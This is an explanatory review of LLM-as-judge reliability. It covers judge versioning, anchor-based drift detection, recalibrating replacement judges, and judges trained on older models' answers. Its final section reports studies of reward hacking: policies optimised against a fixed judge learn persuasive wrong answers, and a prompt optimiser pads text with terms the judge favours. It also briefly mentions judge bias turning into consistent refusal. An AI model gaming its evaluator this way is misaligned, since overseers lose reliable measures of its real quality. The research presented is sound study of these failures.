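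Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. The paper that introduced a method called UDDIA compared new scores for that method with competitors' scores taken from an earlier paper. Re-scoring all the outputs with a single, later version of the classifier lowered UDDIA's toxicity score from 33.2% to 23.6%, but made the method look more toxic relative to its competitors than in the original comparison. The new ranking applies the same standard to every method, though it may still be wrong because the later classifier may have errors of its own.

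### How benchmarks name and replace their judges

Current benchmarks deal with this problem partly through version numbers. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers stay faithful to a document, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as judges. A model's score was the average over all three judges and 1,719 examples. The benchmark later became FACTS Grounding v2, with improved judges, and Google DeepMind (2025) published results for 15 leading models on a suite that includes it. Readers can tell from the new version number that they should not compare v2 scores directly with the original ones. A model with only an original score needs a new evaluation before its results can be added to the v2 table.

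A provider can change the version behind a model's name, so an evaluator who wants to repeat a measurement needs the version's date, the prompt and the settings as well as the name. Choosing an exact version is called pinning. Ayyagari requested the judges by general names without dates but checked the version the server reported, which stayed the same throughout the main experiment.

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 also fix the opponent. Their judges compare each new model's answers with those of a dated version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314 for Arena-Hard and gpt-4-1106-preview for AlpacaEval 2. A benchmark can save the opponent's answers and keep using them after the provider retires that model. Saved verdicts can't replace a retired judge, because each new model's answers need new verdicts.

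A provider can therefore end a series of measurements by retiring the judge. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro version, but the older version disappeared from the platform during the study. An operator who needs the same judge for years can avoid this by using an open model and keeping a copy of its weights. An operator who depends on a provider should save all graded outputs and run the replacement judge on them before the old one becomes unavailable.

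Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks re-score a control set of texts every time they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the benchmark should re-score all the earlier models. If it can't, it should mark their old results as outdated or remove them.

Control scores can also vary slightly when nothing has changed, because pinning a judge does not make its verdicts fully repeatable. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at a temperature of zero. On average, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A likely cause is that servers process requests in batches, which can change the order of calculations and therefore how numbers are rounded, but Ayyagari did not test this.

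Most of this variation averages out over a benchmark. Each judge put the same model first in all ten Arena-Hard runs. The middle of the ranking was less stable, and Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Even with a perfectly repeatable judge, five to seven of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on Arena-Hard would be too close to separate, because the benchmark has a limited number of questions.

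### Detecting a changed judge with an anchor set

Re-scoring a control set can reveal that a judge has changed. Li uses an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs and their human labels, to tell whether the judge or the product caused a fall in the score. Changes to the product cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge.

The company first measures how far the judge's scores are from the human labels. If both run from 0 to 1, the gap on one anchor is

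g = (y − h + 1)/2,

where y is the judge's score and h is the human label. A gap of 0.5 means that they are equal. The baseline, g₀, is the average gap over all anchors at the start. The judge does not have to agree with people at that point, because the method looks only for changes from the baseline.

During monitoring, the judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as once for every five product outputs. The method keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1, and multiplies it after each re-scored anchor. To test whether the judge has become stricter, it multiplies by

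e = 1 + λ(g₀ − g).

A stricter judge gives lower scores, so g falls, e tends to exceed 1 and the evidence grows. A second running total uses the opposite sign to test whether the judge has become more lenient. The number λ controls how much each result counts. The method chooses λ from earlier results only and limits its size so that the evidence cannot become negative.

If the judge has not changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the evidence does not tend to grow. In that case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches a threshold c to at most 1/c, no matter how long the monitoring continues. Each of the R rubrics has two running totals, one for each direction of change, so setting the threshold at 2R/α keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below α.

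For one rubric and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 2/0.05 = 40. Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and the judge's scores then fall by 0.10, so g becomes 0.45. If λ is 1, the multiplier is 1.05. If every re-scored anchor gave this multiplier, the evidence after n anchors would be 1.05ⁿ, which first passes 40 at n = 76. With one anchor for every five outputs, the alarm would come after about 380 outputs. In practice the gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the evidence goes down as well as up.

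A separate process checks for drops in product quality. A cheap judge scores every output, a more expensive one scores a sample, and an alarm goes off when the accumulated evidence reaches a separate threshold. A stricter judge lowers scores on both the product and the anchors, so the product alarm may go off before the alarm for a changed judge.

The attribution rule therefore includes a waiting period, or guard window, of W outputs. The rule attributes an alarm to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds alone, before the product alarm, or no more than W outputs after it. It attributes an alarm to the product if the product alarm sounds first and no anchor alarm follows within W outputs. A longer window gives the anchors more time to reach their threshold but delays any finding that the product has changed. If both the judge and the product have changed, the rule attributes the alarm to the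 judge, because the evidence of a product change came from a judge that is no longer reliable.

### How well the method works

Li tested the method on human-rated assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Each simulated run had 1,200 outputs, with any change beginning at output 300. The main setup used 200 anchors and re-scored one for every five outputs.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The new judge was more lenient by at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Another table gives a detection rate of 97%, which could mean that two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The typical delay was 498 outputs, so a company with little traffic might wait a long time to learn of such a change. The method detected the change in only four of 60 runs when it used 50 anchors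 and one re-scoring for every 20 outputs.

This first test is weak evidence about attribution, because the product alarm goes off only when scores fall, and a lenient judge raises them. A harder test used the same judge model with a stricter prompt. In 60 runs only the judge changed, and in another 60 the product also got worse. Li repeated the test on human-rated summaries from the TL;DR dataset without adjusting the method. The table shows how often the rule attributed the change in scores to the judge.

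| Guard window (outputs) | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

In the remaining runs, the method attributed the score change to the product. The paper's abstract reports 240 out of 240 for summaries, but the results table contains 120 runs. The method did better on summaries because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more, so the anchor's alarm went off sooner. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was milder and harder to detect on summaries, where the method caught it in 50 of 60 runs.

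In half of the runs in the table, the judge had changed and the product had also got worse. These runs are easier than they look, because the result counts as correct if the rule flags the judge, even though the company still does not know about the problem with its product. To find that problem, it would have to fix or replace the judge and measure the product again. On assistant answers with the longest window, the rule was right in 57 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

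With too few anchors, the rule can wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the product. In a test with an artificially stricter judge, 50 anchors were used and one was re-scored for every 20 outputs. The rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed, because the product alarm went off long before the anchors could reach their threshold. A company that samples more of its product's outputs therefore also needs to re-score anchors more often.

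The method's clearest advantage over a simpler test is its low rate of false alarms. Li compared it with a z-test, a standard statistical test for a difference in averages, applied to the latest anchor scores after every new result, which Li describes as the industry's default practice. In runs where nothing changed, the z-test gave a false alarm 75% of the time on assistant answers and 67% of the time on summaries, compared with 3% on both datasets for the anchor method. The z-test's rate is so high because a 5% error rate applies to one test, and a company that tests after every result has many chances of a false alarm.

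The full system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every output. Re-scoring the anchors accounted for about 20 percentage points of that. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels.

### Changes that anchors miss

Anchors can reveal only changes that affect the judge's scores on them. If a new version grades computer code differently and few anchors contain code, evidence of the change will grow slowly or not at all. Li combines anchors from all topics, which helps detect changes that affect every topic but makes changes in a single topic harder to detect.

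Opposite changes can also cancel out, because the method tracks the average gap. Zhang and Yang tested the upgrade from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 and found that Gemma 4 was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average difference was only 0.11 standard deviations. An evaluator who looked only at the average could conclude that the two versions were nearly the same, although they often ranked proposals differently.

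Anchors do not reveal when a fixed judge makes more mistakes on new kinds of answers. Suppose the system in the earlier example keeps its true pass rate of 0.60 but starts writing in an unfamiliar style, and the judge now passes only 80% of correct answers instead of 90%. The score falls from 0.62 to 0.56. The anchors are old answers in the old style, so their scores do not change, and anyone applying Li's rule would wrongly conclude that the product got worse. If incorrect answers instead became more persuasive and the judge passed 35% of them, the score would rise to 0.68 without any improvement in the system.

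Detecting this requires gold labels on recent outputs, such as the roughly 300 examples that people rated each week in the Netflix trial. The human labels on the anchors can become outdated too. If the company changes its definition of a good answer, it has to relabel the anchors and calculate a new baseline.

### Scoring the same outputs with both judges

When an operator replaces a judge deliberately, both versions are usually available for a while, so the operator can score the same saved outputs with both. Any difference in scores then comes from the judges or from random variation. Running the old judge twice shows how much random variation to expect.

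The safest next step is to re-score all earlier outputs with the new judge, so that every result is on the same scale. If this is too expensive, the operator may try to convert the old scores to the new judge's scale. Subtracting the average difference between the judges' scores is often wrong, as in the example of the two judges at the beginning of this section.

| True pass rate | Old judge's score | New judge's score | Difference |
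|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 | −0.01 |

The new judge differs mainly in how it grades incorrect answers, so scores change most for systems that give many of them. An operator who measured the difference on the middle system and subtracted four points from every old score would overrate the weak system and underrate the strong one. A linear conversion would work here, because each judge's error rates are the same for every system.

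Real replacements are often less regular. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones for the Qwen and Gemma upgrades. Even when they used all 220 proposals in one of their sets, the line explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Conversion could correct most of the shift in the average score for Qwen, but for Gemma, every conversion they tried predicted the new scores worse than the unchanged old scores did.

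The difference remained when both versions had the same facts about each proposal, so the new judge was probably not just better informed. Results on one task may not apply to another. The new Mistral version barely distinguished between research proposals but could still separate good from bad in a code review test, so operators should compare judges on the kind of output they intend to grade.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before an operator adopts a new version. The operator scores a small set of outputs of known quality and first checks whether the scores still distinguish between them. If more than half of the scores are identical, or good and bad outputs get nearly the same scores, the operator should not use the new judge. The operator then compares how the two versions rank the outputs. If the rankings differ more between versions than between repeated runs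 of either version, the operator should re-score the old outputs or keep the old judge. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, and more than 10% of outputs cross the pass mark, converting the scores may be enough.

All three main upgrades failed the comparison of order when Zhang and Yang ran it on the larger set of proposals, including Qwen, whose scores had mostly shifted in one direction. Simple conversion may therefore rarely be enough.

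They chose the limits after seeing some of the data, then tested them when GPT-5.5 later replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge. The check correctly showed that the new judge was stricter but could still separate good proposals from bad ones. However, it underestimated the effect. About 12.5% of the test outputs crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of the larger set. After conversion, 19% of the proposals in the larger set still got a different result.

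Re-scoring part of the old material can be a reasonable compromise. For the Qwen upgrade, Zhang and Yang tried to identify the proposals that the new judge would put in its top 30%. They measured the overlap between the two selections with F1, which is 1 when the selections are identical. Converted scores gave an F1 of 0.83. Re-scoring 80 to 150 proposals with the new judge and estimating the rest raised the F1 to between 0.90 and 0.94.

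### Revising only the judge's prompt

An operator can also keep the judge's weights and revise its prompt when its agreement with people falls. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this repeatedly. It uses "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less with people as the outputs change, a problem that anchors cannot detect.

Their judges rated German and English conversations with shopping chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5. Each simulated run had 500 conversation turns, and the system received the human rating after every turn. Optimisation software revised the judge's prompt at six scheduled points, using only the turns it had already seen. One method asked a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to write twelve new rubrics, tested them alongside the current one and kept the best. Other methods added rules or worked examples to the prompt.

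After turn 214, the researchers suddenly changed the mix of high and low human ratings. For example, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and low-rated turns coming first, the rubric method's revised prompt had 58% less error than the original prompt just before the change and 12% more immediately after it. By the end of the run, further revisions had brought its error to 25% below the original's. The early revisions had probably fitted the prompt too closely to the first set of turns, although the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

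By the end, every method that Kleinkop and colleagues tested under this change did better than the original prompt, but most had not fully regained their earlier advantage. No method was best for both judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. Revising the prompt as soon as the error increased worked better than waiting for the next scheduled revision. For the rubric method, the best such rule reduced the average error over the run from 0.53 to 0.47 points, but it required more revisions.

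These results are probably optimistic for a real product. The system received an accurate human rating for every turn immediately, whereas a company would get fewer ratings and get them later. The researchers also used only one dataset and three runs of each type. A change in the mix of ratings may be easier to handle than answers of a kind the judge has never seen.

Revising the prompt can restore the judge's agreement with people, but, like replacing the model, it means that new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. The six scheduled revisions could produce seven different prompts in a single run of 500 turns. To follow a trend across these revisions, an operator has to score a saved set of outputs with both the old and the new prompt. This is easier than comparing two models because the operator can keep every prompt, but it still requires the provider to keep offering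 the same model.

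## Do judges trained on older models' answers still work on newer models?

Re-scoring old anchors cannot show whether a fixed judge makes more mistakes on newer models' answers. Singh and colleagues tested this directly and found that judges fine-tuned on weaker models' answers were a few percentage points less accurate on stronger models' answers. Judges fine-tuned on the stronger models' answers were about four points more accurate on those answers than judges fine-tuned on the weaker ones. But models with no training as judges also lost about as much accuracy when they moved from weaker to stronger models' answers, so much of the drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

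### A simulated change of generation

The main experiment used olympiad-style problems from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000. Nine open models answered each problem 20 times, and their success rates fell into two groups. The four weaker models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were right in 17% to 26% of attempts. The five stronger ones, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right in 42% to 50%. The weaker group represented the models that exist when an operator trains a judge, and the stronger group represented models released later.

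Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models. Accuracy here means consistent accuracy, and independent guesses would score 25%.

Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B as judges, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO or a combination of the two. For each base model and method, they trained one judge on about 70,000 pairs from weaker models and another on about 70,000 pairs from stronger ones. No judge was given answers from its own base model. The main tests used about 2,500 pairs from each group, on problems that were not in the training data. According to the 2026 version of the paper, both test sets contain the same problems, so the choice of problems cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

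### Four measures of change

The table gives the accuracy of the Mistral judge trained with DPO, and of the same model before any training as a judge.

| Judge | On weaker models' answers | On stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Trained on weaker models' answers | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| Trained on stronger models' answers | 66.30% | 69.73% |

Let Acc_e(J_t) be the accuracy on answers from group e of a judge trained on answers from group t. The four measures for this judge, in percentage points, are

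FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) = 69.73 − 65.36 = 4.37

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26

CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) = 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43.

FutureProof is the change in the old judge's accuracy when it grades new answers instead of old ones. RefreshAdvantage is the gain in accuracy on new answers from switching to a retrained judge, and BackCompatibility is the effect of the same switch on old answers. CompatibilityShift compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old answers with its accuracy on new ones.

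RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility are better evidence about the effect of retraining because they compare two judges on the same answers. FutureProof and CompatibilityShift compare different answers, so they also depend on how hard each group's answers are to judge.

### Results in mathematics

| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
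|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
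| Mistral 24B | SFT + DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 3.6 points on average. The paper gives no margins of error. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, the 95% margin for each judge's drop would be roughly ±2.6 points, so the smallest drops could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain all nine drops, although the judges shared test problems, so their results are not independent.

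Retraining helped in every case. The gain was at most 2.0 points with SFT alone and between 4.0 and 7.6 points with the two methods that use DPO. The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to the Mistral judge trained with DPO, but the raw accuracies show that this judge gained 4.4 points and that the 7.6-point gain came from Ministral with SFT and DPO combined. The 4.4-point figure undermines the paper's suggestion that larger judges gain more from retraining with DPO, because the two smaller judges gained 7.0 and 4.3 points with it.

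On the old answers, the retrained judges were only 1.1 points less accurate on average, and three of the nine were more accurate. Singh and colleagues therefore describe them as drop-in replacements. That is reasonable if the operator needs only accurate verdicts, but not if new scores must be comparable with old ones to track a trend.

### Harder answers or an outdated judge?

The old judges may have done worse on the new answers because their training was out of date, or because the new answers are harder for any judge. The untrained base models help separate these explanations, since the choice of training answers could not have affected them. They also did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 3.0 points for Llama, 4.7 for Ministral and 2.7 for Mistral. Their average drop of 3.5 points is almost the same as that of the trained judges.

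Training the Mistral judge with DPO on weaker models' answers raised its accuracy by 27.8 points on those answers and by 27.3 points on stronger models' answers, so nearly all of the improvement transferred. This comparison is less informative for the two smaller models. They scored between 28% and 34% before training, which is close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Other work from the same research group also suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, none trained as judges, judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge saw a single answer, without a reference answer, and decided whether it was correct. As the models giving the answers became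 stronger, the judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of the right ones. An operator who corrects a newer model's pass rate using the judge's error rates on older models would therefore tend to overrate the newer model.

Difficulty alone cannot explain the benefit of retraining. If the stronger models' answers were just harder to judge, the retrained judges should also have done worse on them, but eight of the nine did better on them than on the weaker models' answers. The retrained judges must have learned something from the new answers that they could not learn from the old ones. The old judges had mostly kept their skill, but newer training data would have improved them. RefreshAdvantage measures that improvement, so it is a better guide than FutureProof to whether retraining is worthwhile.

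### How far the simulation resembles real ageing

The experiment used a model's strength as a stand-in for its age. Newer models are usually stronger, but Qwen2.5 7B, in the stronger group, came out in September 2024, a month before Ministral 8B, in the weaker group. Separating the effects of age and strength would require models of equal ability from different years, whose answers might still differ in style and length. All nine models date from June 2024 to March 2025, so the experiment covers less than a year of progress. A judge's performance could fall further if an operator keeps it for several years.

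The test pairs also differ from what a benchmark needs. Singh and colleagues could use a problem only if a model got it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts. This excluded between 35% and 64% of the problems, depending on the model. The excluded problems were mostly hard ones for a weak model and mostly easy ones for a strong model, so the results apply to problems near the limit of each model's ability.

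Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the experiment could not test whether an old judge is biased for or against new models. Such a bias would distort a benchmark that compares an old model with a new one. An old judge could remain almost as accurate at comparing answers from the same model and still underrate a newer model whose style is unfamiliar. The models also had not been trained against the judge, as a policy is in reinforcement learning, so their mistakes were not adapted to its weaknesses.

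### A smaller effect outside mathematics

For the 2026 version of the paper, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro, whose questions cover 14 fields including law, psychology and philosophy. They trained only the Ministral and Mistral judges, each on about 10,000 pairs.

The old judges again did worse on stronger models' answers, but only by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The untrained models fell by 1.3 and 1.4 points, more than most of the trained judges, so there is little sign that training on old answers caused the fall. Singh and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller on questions that depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning. The smaller training set could also have affected the results.

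Retraining still raised accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 1.3 to 4.4 points, averaging 2.7. It also raised accuracy on the weaker models' answers by an average of 0.7 points. Some of the benefit on MMLU-Pro may therefore come from stronger models' answers being better training material in general, rather than from their resemblance to the test answers.

### Updating an old judge or training a new one

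The retrained judges in these comparisons were trained from the base model. An operator can instead continue training the existing judge on new answers, which takes less training. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO judges in mathematics, and the update took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from the base model.

| Base model | Test answers | Old judge | Updated judge | Newly trained judge |
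|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Weaker models | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 8B | Stronger models | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | Weaker models | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Stronger models | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | Weaker models | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 24B | Stronger models | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that updating gives more balanced results than training only on old or only on new answers. This is true of the Ministral and Mistral judges, whose accuracy on the two groups of answers differed by less than a point after the update. But the update didn't make the judges better overall, and on stronger models' answers all three updated judges were about four points less accurate than the newly trained ones.

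The paper also claims that, for Ministral and Mistral, training a new judge has almost no advantage over updating the old one when judging stronger models' answers. It bases this on two RefreshAdvantage values close to zero. But the raw accuracies show that these values compare the updated judge with the old one, so they mean the update hardly helped.

The updates did raise accuracy by about three points for both Ministral and Mistral on stronger models' new answers to problems from the training data. The extra training may have taught the judges more about particular problems than about judging. Weakening the DPO penalty for moving away from the old judge reduced accuracy on stronger models' answers to new problems to 53.1% for Ministral and 62.4% for Mistral, both below the old judges.

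These results do not rule out updating. The newly trained judges had almost three times as many training steps on the stronger models' answers as the updated judges, and the experiment did not test a longer update or one with new problems. Before using an updated judge, an operator should compare it with the old one on new problems, because the update may not have improved it.

### New questions can matter more than new models

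Benchmarks change their questions as well as the models they test. To measure how new questions affect judges, Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on problems from the training data with their accuracy on new problems. The answers were new in both cases.

The Mistral judge trained with DPO on stronger models' answers scored 79.1% on familiar problems and 69.7% on new ones. The untrained Mistral model scored 37.7% on the familiar problems and 38.0% on the new ones, so the new problems were not harder. In mathematics, accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by almost five points on average, more than the average fall on newer models' answers. On MMLU-Pro, it fell in all 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

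Training may have taught the judges the correct answers to specific problems. A judge that remembers the answer can pick which of the two solutions reaches it without following the reasoning. SFT usually led to smaller drops than the methods that used DPO, but it produced less accurate judges in most cases.

Training a judge on a benchmark's own questions can help while those questions stay the same, but some of the benefit disappears when they change. An operator who tests a judge on its training problems will therefore overestimate its accuracy on a new edition of the benchmark.

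Huang, Bu and colleagues found a similar weakness in earlier fine-tuned judges, which could beat GPT-4 on test sets like their training data but generalised less well (*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*). However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with their base models and found that the fine-tuned versions were better in most cases. An operator choosing between a small fine-tuned judge and a large prompted one should test both on questions that neither has seen.

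### Do prompted judges age too?

A prompted judge isn't trained on older models' answers, but if its weights stay the same while the models it grades improve, their mistakes can still become harder for it to detect. This happened with the prompted judges that Zhou and colleagues tested. Most of those were small open models, and the strongest, GPT-4o, is now well behind the frontier. No published study appears to have tested a single fixed frontier judge against gold labels on successive generations of models.

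Whether such a judge falls behind depends partly on whether it must be able to answer a question itself to judge other models' answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one earlier study that found a strong correlation between answering and judging ability, and another that argued the two do not necessarily go together. Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship depends on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference, and on the hardest ones it helped only above a certain level. Studies that average over a whole dataset could therefore reach different conclusions if their datasets differ in difficulty.

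These results also suggest that switching to a stronger judge will not always help. Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter out wrong answers and measured how much this raised the share of correct ones. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than Qwen2.5 7B, and neither helped much.

Some evidence from 2026 is more favourable to older judges. *CapTrack* (2026), which measures the abilities that models lose during further training, uses GPT-4o-mini as its default judge. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated strongly with those from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much more capable models. The measured changes in ability also depended little on the choice of judge, with an average standard deviation between judges of 1.1 percentage points. An old judge may therefore be good enough to measure how a model has changed. But agreement between judges does not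 establish agreement with gold labels, because all the judges could miss the same errors.

An old test set can also make an outdated judge look adequate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks. JudgeBench, a harder set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, separated the judges 4.5 times as sharply as MT-Bench did. Some judges' rankings changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. A good result on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge can handle difficult answers from current models.

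An operator who checks a judge against a small sample of gold labels on a new model's answers will find only large problems. For a judge with a true accuracy of about 67%, 300 labelled pairs give a 95% margin of error of about ±5 points, which is wider than the average fall that Singh and colleagues measured. With 2,500 pairs, the margin is just under ±2 points.

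## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed judge?

A fixed judge's false-positive rate can rise during training, because the policy learns to give more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Error rates measured before training may therefore be far lower than the rates during training.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question. Correct answers make up 60% and get a score of 0.9 from the judge. Plainly wrong answers make up 35% and get 0.1. The remaining 5% are wrong but persuasive, and get 1.0. The judge looks good on these answers, with an AUC of 0.875. Now let training maximise the objective from the first section, the expected score minus β times the KL distance from the starting model π₀. The best possible policy is

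π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

so each answer's probability grows by a factor that depends on its score r. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

| β | Correct answers | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 87% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 62% | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 7% | 0.99 |

Mild optimisation mostly removes the plainly wrong answers, so accuracy rises. Stronger optimisation replaces correct answers with persuasive wrong ones, because the judge scores those slightly higher. The judge's average score rises throughout, so an operator who watched only that score would miss the collapse in accuracy. If the judge had scored correct answers and persuasive wrong ones both at 0.9, accuracy would have levelled off at 92%. The collapse comes from wrong answers among the highest-scoring ones, which may be too rare for a test on the starting model's answers to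 find.

A policy can also learn from answers that the judge is less likely to accept than it should be. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how this tendency in the judge can become a consistent refusal in the trained model.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reprints the curves and uses the gap between the two scores to measure overoptimisation.

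For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in the large model's score with

R(d) = d(a − b·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that value. An operator who knew a and b could stop at the peak, but estimating them takes gold labels.

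Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit and that the size of the policy made little difference. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) points out that they compared only two policy sizes and noted that other internal findings contradicted the policy-size result.

The amount of training data for the reward model also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula that covers both the amount of preference data and the strength of optimisation. In tests with gold labels from a 70-billion-parameter model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

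DPO and related methods do not use a separate reward model, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they also get worse when they move the policy too far from its starting point. The problem can also occur when only the prompt changes. When Wahi used software to optimize a prompt against a judge, the software detected that the judge gave weight to certain terms and changed the prompt so that every explanation included them. The score rose, but the added text had no useful content.

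### Small policies on school mathematics

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The judge received each problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang formed 12 policy–judge pairs from the two policies and eight fixed judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each pair two to four times. Training had no KL penalty.

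In all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance, the judge accepted more answers after training. But average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value in any pair. For example, when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged the smaller policy, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

The table shows all the results for the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 0.33. For the false-positive rates, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

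| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate, before → late in training | Held-out answers accepted, before → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 |
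| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Correct answers as reward | – | – | – | 0.32 |

The last row is a control that tests whether the training method can work with a perfect reward. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points with gold rewards (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress under them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its failure to improve in the 0.57-to-0.91 case is not evidence against the judge. The steepest declines do count as evidence against the judges, because accuracy barely changed with the gold reward but fell to 0.02 with the smallest OLMo judge.

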